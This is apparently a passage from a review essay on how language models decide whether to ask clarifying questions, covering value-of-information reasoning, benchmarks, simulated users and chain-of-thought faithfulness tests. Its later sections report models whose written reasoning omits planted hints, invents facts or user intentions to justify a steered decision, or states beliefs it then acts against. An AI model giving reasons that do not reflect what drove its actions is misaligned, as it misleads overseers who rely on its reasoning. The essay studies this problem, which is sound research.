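The instruction about asking is probably the most important difference. Suppose a model reasons long enough to notice that a request has two readings. If its prompt says it must ask about anything unclear, it has a reason to ask. If the prompt sets a high bar for asking, the model can use the same reasoning to argue that one reading is more likely and answer. More reasoning could therefore lead to more or fewer questions, depending on the prompt. Huang, Qin and colleagues had already found that inviting questions makes models ask more. But none of these studies tested the effect of reasoning directly by running one model at several levels of effort under both kinds of instruction.

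The reply format matters too. The Minecraft builder fills in a form with blocks to add, blocks to remove and a question, so it can ask and act in the same turn. On CondAmbigQA, a model that asks has to postpone its answer. An 8-billion-parameter version of R1 was tested in both the Minecraft study and the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues. It asked readily in the first but was poor at abstaining in the second, where the prompt also told it what to do if information was missing. An instruction alone may therefore not be enough when asking means giving up an answer the model has already started to work out.

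How much reasoning helps may also depend on what kind of information is missing. If a user asks who played Santa, a model that thinks longer can recall which film is best known and reasonably assume the user means that one. But a model can't work out what colour of block the architect has in mind, however long it thinks.

Finally, model families differ in how much they ask, so a result for GPT-5.4-mini may not hold for other models. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long agent tasks and used a language model to judge the agents' questions. Among trials where the agent asked questions, the judge flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% and Gemini models for asking too little in 31%.

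Neither the CondAmbigQA prompt nor the Minecraft prompt specified the penalty for a question or a mistake, so a model can't be expected to match REVOIR's decisions. A fairer test would give the model both figures, for example 3 minutes for a question and 50 minutes wasted if the report goes to the wrong person, and then repeat the task with the 50 minutes reduced to 4. A model that weighs the two figures in its reasoning should ask which Sam is meant when a mistake wastes 50 minutes, and send the report without asking when it wastes 4.

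## Using the answers and knowing when to stop

After each reply, an assistant has to update its belief, rescore the remaining questions and stop asking when none is worth the time it takes. In the Sam example, this takes one round. The user says "Lee", and the expected loss from mistakes falls from 11 to 1. The question about the format is still worth 1 and takes 3 minutes, so the assistant sends the report. It doesn't need to score that question, because the remaining loss is already smaller than the time any question would take.

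Updating and stopping are harder when replies are unreliable. Suppose again that the user names the wrong Sam one time in ten:

| Replies so far | Probability of Lee | Expected loss from a wrong recipient | Value of asking again | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10.0 | 5.0 | Ask |
| "Lee" | 0.97 | 1.4 | 0 | Send to Lee |
| "Ortiz" | 0.31 | 15.4 | 10.4 | Ask again |
| "Ortiz", "Ortiz" | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0 | Send to Ortiz |
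| "Ortiz", "Lee" | 0.80 | 10.0 | 5.0 | Ask again |

The reply "Lee" confirms what the assistant already thought, so it can stop asking. The reply "Ortiz" is surprising enough that a second question is worth more than the first. With a fixed limit of one question, the assistant would stop after either reply. The table assumes that errors in the replies are independent, but a user who misread the question once may misread it again, so the assistant should reword the question when it asks a second time.

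### Questions that pay off only together

One-step lookahead can stop too early. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the report to the Sam who is presenting to the client, but doesn't know which Sam that is. One Sam presents on Thursday and the other on Friday. The user knows which day the client is coming, and a colleague knows who presents on Thursday. All combinations are equally likely, each question takes 3 minutes, and a wrong recipient still wastes 50 minutes. This example ignores the format.

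If the assistant sends the report at once, the expected loss is 25 minutes. Learning only the day leaves the two Sams equally likely to be the recipient, as does learning only who presents on Thursday. Each question alone is worth 0, so an assistant using one-step lookahead sends the report without asking. Asking both questions takes 6 minutes but identifies the recipient, which avoids the expected loss.

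Scoring questions by information gain about the recipient doesn't help, because each question gains 0 bits. *Depth or Description?* (2026) describes the same problem in parity tasks, where a single bit gives no information about the label until the rest of its block is known. One remedy is to score questions by what they reveal about the underlying situation, which here is one of four combinations of day and presenter. Either question rules out two of them. A more selective method, equivalence-class edge cutting, counts the pairs of hypotheses that a question separates, but only if they call for different actions. It would credit both questions here but not a question that couldn't affect the recipient. The method has a mathematical guarantee, but on the smallest parity task in the paper the guarantee requires about 28 tests, and the budget is three.

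Another remedy is to value questions in groups. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991, reposted in 2013), studied systems that help doctors choose tests. They point out that the usual procedure contradicts itself, because it scores each test as if it were the last and then considers another. Scoring every possible sequence would take far too long, so they propose a shortcut for cases where no single test is worth its cost. The program ranks the tests by net value, then scores the first two together, the first three together, and so on. If any group is worth its cost, the program runs the top-ranked test and starts again.

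In the client example, the shortcut finds that the pair of questions is worth asking, but it can start with the wrong question. If the format is also unknown, asking about it has a net value of −2, compared with −3 for each of the other two questions, so it ranks first. Asking all three takes 9 minutes and saves 26, so the assistant goes ahead and asks about the format first. The total comes to 9 minutes, compared with 7 for the best plan and 26 for sending at once.

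One-step lookahead often does well in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which using it didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of a system for diagnosing congenital heart disease. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) also reports that choosing one question at a time often works well, and suggests tree search for questions that are useful only because they lead to better ones. Hu and colleagues' tree of questions can be used for this.

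In twenty questions, a player who could always split the remaining items in half would have little reason to look further ahead, but Kriz and colleagues note that a model may not always be able to think of such a question. Even so, looking three questions ahead in their simulated animal games helped only about as much as looking two ahead, leaving 18.0 animals instead of 20.3. Everyday requests may more often resemble the client example, where one fact matters only in light of another, but none of these studies measured how common such cases are.

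### From one missing fact to several

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested the simplest case, in which one missing fact would settle the problem and the model picks the question from a list. The best models picked the right question more than 90% of the time on school mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on logic puzzles, at 50%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did best on planning problems with stacked blocks, at 47%. A simple search program, allowed to go ten steps deep, found the right question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles.

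Prompting for a chain of thought didn't help consistently. On the planning problems, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 8% to 34% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24% to 16%. The models correctly answered at least one completed version of nearly every logic puzzle, although a true-or-false answer is easy to guess.

A problem with several missing facts becomes a *QuestBench* problem once the model has found all but one. MT-InfoSeek, the benchmark introduced in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, covers the earlier steps. It has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and twenty questions. More than half are school mathematics problems, which most tested models handle almost without error, so the other fields are more informative. Except in twenty questions, the smallest set of facts that would settle each problem is known, and $k$ is the size of that set.

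A player may need fewer than $k$ questions, depending on the answers. Suppose an animal that can swim must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts: whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. If the player first learns that it has gills, it must be the shark, and the player can stop. A model that planned three questions and asked them all would ask two unnecessary ones.

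The main measure is final sufficiency, which is whether the facts a model collected leave only one possible answer, regardless of its final reply. Correct answers alone can be misleading. On an older medical benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right diagnosis or treatment in roughly 60% to 70% of cases without asking anything. MT-InfoSeek makes such guesses less useful by including versions of each problem with the same opening facts but different answers.

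Models nearly always recognised that a logic puzzle was incomplete, judging only 0.6% of the puzzles to be solvable as given. They were much worse at estimating how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number 94% of the time when one fact was missing, 50% when two were and 26% when three were. With two missing, models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. The options were balanced around two, so this bias doesn't come from the range of choices. No model named exactly the two missing facts more than 40% of the time.

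### Stopping too early and asking too much

A model that does badly at naming the whole set in advance can still find it by asking one question at a time. The table shows results for the logic puzzles, where a model could ask up to ten questions.

| Model | Facts missing | Collected enough | Answered correctly | Average turns | Kept asking after it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.1 | 58.5% |
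| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 3 | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 | 23.3% |

With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer than three questions on average and usually stopped before it had enough information. Its accuracy was 67.5%, close to the 70% or so it would have scored by answering correctly when it had enough information and flipping a coin otherwise. GPT-5 nearly always collected enough information but usually kept asking questions afterwards.

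This benchmark doesn't penalize questions, so GPT-5's habit of taking extra turns looks better than it might with a real user. With three facts missing, GPT-5 took 1.9 more turns than Gemini 3 Flash and answered 30 percentage points more of the puzzles correctly. The extra turns are worthwhile if a wrong answer is worse than asking about 6 questions. With one fact missing, that threshold rises to about 28 questions. Sending the report to the wrong Sam is as bad as asking 17 questions, so GPT-5's extra turns would be worthwhile with three facts missing but wasteful with one. An assistant that weighed these losses would stop sooner when only one fact was missing.

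To see how far early stopping explained the failures, the researchers rejected any answer that a model gave before it had asked $k$ questions. On puzzles with three facts missing, this raised Qwen3-30B's rate of collecting enough information from 27.5% to 53.2%. A smaller Qwen model improved from 56.0% to 65.7%, while GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B didn't improve significantly. The rejections signaled that more information was needed, and a user wouldn't normally give that signal. Even with that help, Qwen3-30B failed to collect enough on nearly half the puzzles, so it was also asking about the wrong facts.

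How soon a model stops also depends on the task. On the logic puzzles with three missing facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough information only 38% of the time, far below GPT-5. On the gene-regulation problems with four missing facts, it did so about 90% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 63% of the time on one type and 52% on the other. We therefore can't say that either model generally stops too early.

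An assistant that knows more may also be able to stop asking sooner. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measures sufficiency by how often a particular model answers correctly with the given information, so the same facts can be enough for one model and too few for another. This suits an assistant better than final sufficiency, since an assistant can stop when it is likely enough to be right, even if other answers remain possible. The method trains an estimator to predict the model's success rate before it answers. If the estimate is calibrated, it could be used directly to compare asking with acting.

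### What the first chain of thought predicts

MT-InfoSeek also examined what models wrote before their first question on the logic puzzles. A program searched for phrases such as "need to know whether Alice is…" and recorded which facts the model was considering asking about. It also recorded general statements such as "need more information".

Naming useful facts was associated with success. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of considered facts that were useful was associated with 1.7 times the odds of eventually collecting enough facts, compared with 1.005 times for the same increase in general awareness. In one chain of thought, a Qwen model considered asking whether Alice was weary, one of the two facts it needed. It asked about something else first, then asked about the other needed fact on its second turn.

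The wording of the prompt helps explain the result for general awareness. Every model's prompt included a reminder, partly in capital letters, that the initial facts were insufficient and that it must ask questions, so a model that wrote "I need more information" may just have been repeating the prompt. When the researchers removed this reminder, the share of logic puzzles in which the smallest model they tested collected enough facts fell by 14 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini's results barely changed. Awareness may therefore matter more in ordinary conversations, where nobody tells the assistant that something is missing.

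A useless first question did little harm if the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, the share of these games that ended with enough information was within 5 percentage points of the share for games with a useful first question. The comparison excludes games in which the model failed to recover on its second turn, so it doesn't show how often models recover.

### Making use of the replies

Some answers determine what to ask next. In the medical problems, the examination that should follow depends on whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic. GPT-5-mini gave the right recommendation in 82% of cases when it collected all the needed facts in the order of the clinical guideline, and in 62% when it collected them all in another order. These figures are for problems with three missing facts and ten irrelevant topics on the list of possible questions. The order may not have caused the whole difference,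 since a model that doesn't know the guideline is likely both to ask in the wrong order and to misread the answers. Giving GPT-5-mini the guidelines raised its overall accuracy on these problems from 56% to 88%.

In a transfer test, the researchers gave different models the same dialogues from completed games of twenty questions and had them guess the item. This separates how well a model uses answers from how well it chooses questions. Stronger models guessed correctly more often, so some failures in the original games came from poor use of the answers. This fits the Battleship result, in which better questions alone barely raised the weaker models' scores.

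The original games show a similar difference. On one set of 111 items, with GPT-5-mini giving the answers, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini asked almost equally informative questions, but GPT-5 identified 54% of the items and GPT-5-mini 42%. When a Qwen model gave the answers, both identified 40%, so the gap between them isn't reliable.

In one failed game, the answers had established that the item was something like a bear. The small Qwen model playing the game returned to candidates the answers had ruled out, and its final guess was wrong. However good its questions are, an assistant can make the same mistake by asking which Sam the user means, being told "Ortiz", and later filling in Lee's address.

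### Simulated users and real ones

In most of the conversations in these experiments, a program or a language model played the user. Such a user simulator is given the goal and usually states it clearly when asked. A person may be vague, make a mistake or change their mind.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same agent served them all. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too uniform in style. They gave complete information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed their approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to object. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

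Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, outcomes and feedback into a score from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with each simulator to its rate with people. The average gap was 9.6 percentage points when GPT-4o simulated the user and 17.2 when GPT-5.1 did, compared with 8.1 between different groups of people. GPT-4o therefore gave a fairly good estimate of success, even though it behaved unlike a person in other ways. The people were playing a role from written instructions, so a customer with a real problem might differ further from the simulators.

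Other comparisons of simulated and real users found similar differences. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, while people did so in 9.8%. Politeness markers such as "please" appeared in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also found simulated users too wordy and too polite. According to *TRACER* (2026), real customers tend to write briefly and reveal information a little at a time, while simulators often give too much at once.

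How much a simulated user volunteers affects when an assistant can stop asking questions. If the simulator answers "Which Sam?" with "Sam Lee, and please send the PDF", one question has settled both the recipient and the format. If a real user replies only "Lee", the assistant still doesn't know the format. An assistant trained or tested on replies like the simulator's may expect more from a question than it will usually get.

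Vague replies also lower the value of asking. In the Sam example, suppose a share $r$ of users give a reply that fits both Sams, such as "the one I work with". The question is then worth $10(1-r)$ minutes instead of 10, which is less than the 3 minutes it takes once $r$ exceeds 0.7. A question that is barely worth asking in a simulation could easily waste time with real users.

Some benchmarks now make the simulated user less helpful. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) has six types of user, including ones who are vague, contradict themselves or refuse to clarify. It treats a refusal as permission to answer directly, which fits the value-of-information rule because another question is worth nothing if the user won't answer it. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) bases its simulated users on recorded sessions between software developers and coding agents, so their variety has some basis in real behaviour,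 although a language model still writes the replies.

Changes of mind are harder to handle. In MT-InfoSeek, the hidden answer stays the same, and the researchers leave changing and inconsistent replies to future work. Suppose a user says "Lee", then learns that Lee is on holiday and says "Ortiz". Under the table at the start of this section, the two replies would count as a contradiction, and the probability of Lee would return to 0.8. But if the user has changed their mind, the second reply replaces the first, and the assistant should send the report to Ortiz. To tell these cases apart, the assistant needs a hypothesis that the goal has changed, and none of the lists of recipients so far has included one.

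## Testing whether the written reasoning determines the question

A chain of thought can give sound reasons for asking "Which Sam?" even if the model would have asked the same question without them. To find out whether the reasons affect the question, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the question changes too.

### Faithful, correct and plausible

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's output. Faithfulness is different from correctness (here, asking the best question) and plausibility (giving reasons that would convince a reader). If a model wrongly gives Ortiz a probability of 0.05, writes that number down and sends the report to Lee because of it, its reasoning is faithful but its decision is incorrect. If it asks "Which Sam?" out of habit and writes a sound comparison to go with the question, the question is correct and the reasoning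 is plausible but unfaithful.

For Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts labelled chains of thought that four models had written for questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged nearly a quarter of the chains that reached a correct answer to be unfaithful, and nearly half of those that reached a wrong answer to be faithful. But they could only read the text, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps or reasons that seemed to follow a conclusion already made, and would have missed a well-written rationalization. This matters for clarifying questions such as "Which Sam?", which are very easy to justify even when the written reasoning didn't produce them.

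The same limitation affects the benchmark's comparison of eleven automatic detection methods. Language models that judged the text generally agreed best with the experts, and methods that altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed agreed less well. But the models and the experts read the same text, so their agreement doesn't show that the models were better at detecting what produced the answer.

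### Learned habit or explicit planning

A model can learn from training which questions tend to help, and separately learn that sensible-looking reasoning usually comes before a question. The written reasoning would then not determine which question the model asks.

Some evidence suggests that models settle on an action before they write anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a software tool. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Using activations from before the first word of reasoning, the classifiers predicted the decision with a score above 0.90 on both of the study's benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

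The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting on one benchmark, this reversed 62% of Qwen's decisions not to call a tool and 49% of its decisions to call one. For GLM, the figures were 21% and 11%. Pushing in an unrelated direction reversed no decisions. When the push made Qwen call a tool, its reasoning usually contained invented facts or user intentions that supported the call.

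In one of their examples, a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and Qwen normally searches for one immediately. When the researchers pushed it away from the tool call, it wrote almost three times as much reasoning, considered whether the city needed a state, and told the user that the request was incomplete. The researchers had caused this change and the model supplied a reason for it, but someone reading the chain of thought would think the model had noticed a gap and asked about it.

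This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the written reasoning doesn't determine the decision. Some of the prompts offered no tools, so a classifier might predict the decision from the request alone, and the researchers report no comparison with a classifier that saw only the request. They also kept steering the activations while the model wrote its reasoning, so the steering may have changed the decision partly by changing the reasoning. Qwen's decisions were easier to reverse with reasoning switched on than off (62% against 29% for adding a tool call). The classifiers also only separated tool calls from everything else, so they grouped asking the user with answering directly and declining.

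*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did include a text-only classifier for comparison, and got a different result. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak up or stay silent, which is fairly close to deciding whether to ask. A text-only classifier predicted the decision with a score of 0.63. Classifiers trained on the model's activations scored 0.66 before any reasoning, no more than 0.68 three quarters of the way through, and 0.98 at the end. The decision therefore seems to have formed late, although the activations at the end may also reflect a conclusion the model has just written. In longer conversations, the decision was modestly predictable before the reasoning began.

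Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the model to give its decision without reasoning. In that version, the decision could be read from the activations with a score of 0.997 as soon as the model had read the prompt, which is what one would expect of a learned habit. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) adds another case of late decisions. Its detector for needless tool calls by Qwen3-4B had an average precision of 0.08 at the end of the prompt and 0.68 at the end of the reasoning. The point at which a model commits to an action therefore seems to depend on the task and on the model's training.

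Written reasoning may be necessary, rather than decorative, for any task that needs many steps in sequence. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next word. A longer calculation requires storing intermediate results, which the model can do in its chain of thought.

A model needs few steps to choose between two Sams, and even fewer to handle a familiar request. It needs more for the client example, in which two questions are worthless separately but valuable together, and for comparing fifteen questions under fifteen hypotheses. We should therefore expect written reasoning to matter more the harder it is to find the right question. Even when the model needs written reasoning to find the question, that reasoning may be incomplete. The model could do its arithmetic in the chain of thought but leave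 out a consideration that changed its decision.

### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed a model's written reasoning to test whether its answers depended on that reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue, and checked whether the final answer changed.

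For example, in one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning but left the problem unchanged, the model used 20% and calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

The table shows results for four of the eight tasks. The last two columns summarize how often the answer changed across all the points where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning. A value of 0 means it never changed.

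| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its reasoning most where it did badly without it, which fits the argument about serial steps. But on the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer while hardly improving accuracy.

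In a further test, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so the benefit didn't come just from the extra computation that longer text allows. In another, paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model wasn't encoding hidden, useful information in its choice of words. Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks. However, the chains averaged only four sentences, so the results are weak evidence about models that write thousands of words.

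Mendi and Bent found that the simplest version of such tests can overstate how much a model's decisions depend on the content of its reasoning. Cutting their model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without reasoning, the model spoke up at nearly every opportunity, including 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and disrupting the reasoning pushed it back towards that default. The first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the decisions than the filler did, and only this difference reflects the reasoning's content.

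The same problem could easily occur with clarifying questions. If a model asks fewer questions when it reasons, as GPT-5.4-mini did above low effort, cutting its reasoning short might make it ask more because it has returned to its default behavior. A test needs a control text to separate this effect from the effect of removing a particular reason.

### Planting a hint

Another kind of test changes the prompt and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the change's influence. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues pointing to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the cues shifted models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention the cues.

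Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six types of hint in exam questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain isn't necessarily complete.

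Young ran a similar test on twelve open models and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Such rates depend partly on the classifier, so these results don't establish that newer models are more candid. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 chains, and they rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the chains faithful. Two of the classifiers rated 74.8% and 94.8% of R1's chains faithful, both far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported with other prompts and another classifier.

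The classifiers differed mostly in what they counted as an acknowledgement. When the hint was somebody's opinion, one method rated 97% of the chains faithful and another rated 54%, because the first mostly checked for any mention of the hint while the second required the model to treat it as a reason. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by another.

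A hint test for clarifying questions could use example conversations in which the assistant never asks anything. If adding them makes a model send the report to Lee without asking, but the model cites only the user's past messages in its chain of thought, it has left out a cause of its decision. The past messages may also have influenced the decision, so this test can detect an omission but can't show that the stated reasons had no effect.

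*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection to hint tests in general, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes chains of thought that fail the hint test, replaces each with three dots, and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes. This tests whether the reasoning affected the answer, but without a control text, the answer could also change because the replacement disrupts the format, as in Mendi and Bent's experiment.

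### Measuring dependence step by step

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure faithfulness within the chain of thought. A language model first maps which earlier steps each step needs for support. The researchers then measure how much the model's prediction of each step, and of the answer, depends on the earlier text. If $D_2$ is the dependence on the steps that provide support and $D_1$ is the additional dependence on other steps, then

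$$\text{unfaithfulness}=\frac{D_1}{D_1+D_2}.$$

Suppose a chain of thought contains a passing remark that assistants should confirm names, followed by an argument for asking "Which Sam?" based on the probabilities and the 50 minutes at stake. If the question depends mostly on the remark, the chain of thought's unfaithfulness is high, however good the argument is.

To check the measure, the researchers gave models an answer endorsed by an expert and told them to use it without saying so. For Qwen3-30B, the unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems. The measure therefore responds to a hidden influence, though the change is small.

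In every model and dataset tested, answers with higher unfaithfulness were also more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Unfaithfulness was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. If the same held for clarifying questions, the written reasons would be least reliable in close decisions, where a reader most needs them. But the study covered mathematics and factual questions, and measured the model's uncertainty about its own answer, not about what a user wanted.

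### Whether stated confidence predicts the decision

A probability in a chain of thought is easy to compare with what the model does next. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models factual questions along with a document that contradicted the right answer. The models reasoned, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

In 71 cases, the same model gave opposite answers to a question under two different instructions, but its reasoning barely changed. The two chains of reasoning had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for pairs with the same answer and 0.14 for unrelated pairs. For example, when the document claimed that the astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician, Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted the claim under one instruction and rejected it under the other, though both chains gave the same facts about his comets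 and guitar teaching.

The confidence ratings were slightly more informative. In six of the eight models, confidence tended to be lower when the model followed the document, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.23 in magnitude. The two versions of Claude showed almost no overall correlation, because the relationship changed direction depending on the instructions. Jeripity Venkata concludes that monitors should look at expressions of confidence rather than the argument.

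That advice is hard to apply to clarifying questions. The similarity score mainly measures shared content, so two chains about Sam that differ only in putting Ortiz at 0.05 or 0.2 would score as almost identical, even though that number should determine whether the assistant asks. The models also gave their ratings after reasoning, so a rating may reflect a decision the model had already made.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that stated probabilities track behaviour well in strong models. The researchers inferred a model's belief from many of its responses, then checked how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability could recover. It recovered over 90% for the best models and much less for weak ones. Even in a strong model, though, the same internal state could produce both the number and the action, without the written number influencing the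 action.

Conversely, a model can state an accurate belief and act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three decisions in which an agent tried to move into a blocked square. When asked separately, the model correctly reported each time that the way was blocked.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require altering any text. If a stated probability reflects all the information the model has, then among cases with the same stated probability, the model's actions shouldn't be related to the truth. In the Sam example, researchers would collect many requests in which the model gave Ortiz a probability of 0.2. If it asked more often when the user really did mean Ortiz, something other than the written number must have affected whether it asked.

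### Editing the reasoning about Sam

The most direct test would be to edit the hypotheses, their probabilities or the penalty for asking in a model's chain of thought, then check whether its question changes as the value-of-information calculation predicts. No published study appears to have done this. Mendi and Bent's experiment comes closest, but it removed all the reasoning and measured whether the model spoke, not what it asked. In MT-InfoSeek, naming useful facts correlated with collecting enough of them, but that can't show that the naming had any effect. Pedrozo and colleagues compared the questions a model considered with the one it asked, but didn't alter the reasoning.

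Methods for such a test already exist. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and lets the agent continue. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts text at the start of a model's reasoning without changing the user's request, so the model continues as if it had written the text itself.

For the Sam request, the original reasoning would use the same probabilities and losses as before, with Ortiz at 0.2, and the researchers would make one change at a time:

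| Change to the reasoning | Value of asking which Sam | Cost of asking | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | Ask which Sam |
| Reword it, keeping the numbers | 10 | 3 | Ask which Sam |
| Lower Ortiz to 0.10 | 5 | 3 | Ask which Sam |
| Lower Ortiz to 0.05 | 2.5 | 3 | Send to Lee |
| Remove Ortiz from the list | 0 | 3 | Send to Lee |
| Raise the cost of a question to 8 | 10 | 8 | Ask which Sam |
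| Raise the cost of a question to 12 | 10 | 12 | Send to Lee |
| Lower the cost of a question to 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | Ask about the recipient and the format |
| Raise the loss from a wrong format to 40 | 10 | 3 | Ask about the format first |

The last change recreates the earlier case of Sam about to walk on stage. In that case, a model that asks out of habit would still ask about the recipient first.

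Testing changes that should not affect the decision is just as important, because a model might ask less whenever the probability of Ortiz falls, without checking whether the question is still worth asking. Lowering that probability from 0.15 to 0.10 and from 0.10 to 0.05 are equal steps, but only the second crosses the break-even point of 0.06. If the model asked in 90% of runs at 0.15, 85% at 0.10 and 25% at 0.05, it would be responding roughly as the calculation predicts. Rates of 90%, 60% and 30% would suggest a vaguer sense that a lower probability means less need to ask. If the rate stayed at 90% throughout, the written probability would have no visible effect.

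*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) takes a model that makes navigation decisions from images and replaces its reasoning with a fixed text that ends in a decision to turn right. If the model then turns right, it may only be copying that decision. To avoid this in the Sam test, researchers should delete everything after the edited number, including any draft of the question. They should also run a version in which the model has to act immediately, since a model that keeps reasoning may correct the edit.

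If the contact list in the prompt includes Ortiz, a careful model should put him back after the researchers remove him from the reasoning, so such a correction wouldn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the question. The probabilities and the inconvenience to the user are easier to edit if the prompt only hints at them, for example through past messages and a remark that the user is busy. An edited value of 0.05 is then a different estimate rather than an obvious error.

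Researchers would also need to put the same numbers in the prompt. If a loss of 12 minutes doesn't affect the model's decision there either, the model probably can't do the comparison, or doesn't attempt it. If the loss affects the decision when it appears in the prompt but not when it appears in the model's own reasoning, that is much better evidence that the written estimate doesn't determine the decision.

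If the model asks or acts as the table predicts, that would show that it uses numbers in its reasoning when someone else changes them, but not where the original 0.2 came from. A model already inclined to ask could have picked a probability high enough to justify asking, much as Qwen found a reason to query the salon's location. To check for this, researchers could push the model's activations towards asking or acting before it reasons, stop pushing when the reasoning begins, and see whether its estimate for Ortiz changes too.

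## Training models to reason about what to ask

Developers can try to train a model to list the possibilities, weigh them and choose its question accordingly. Most training methods instead reward only a good question or a good final result, without constraining the reasoning the model writes beforehand.

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (*Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, 2024) trained Llama 2-Chat 7B only on the questions it asked. The model played twenty questions with eight possible items. It wrote questions until one split the items evenly, judging for itself which items would give a "yes". A program then paired that question with earlier ones that gained less than 0.8 bits of information. The researchers used 55,000 such pairs for direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the better text in each pair and less likely to write the worse one.

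On new items from familiar categories, the model's success rate rose from 57% to 69%, and its successful games took 5.2 questions instead of 7.1. Training it only to imitate the good questions lowered its success rate to 47%, so also training on the bad ones apparently helped.

The question pairs contained no reasoning. A program compared the questions in each pair while preparing the data, and the model learned to prefer the one the program rated higher. When Mazzaccara and colleagues gave the model a longer, more varied list of 29 items, it won more games than before training (31% against 17%), but its questions in those games were slightly less informative. The learned preference therefore did not fully carry over to longer lists.

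### Turning doubtful steps into questions

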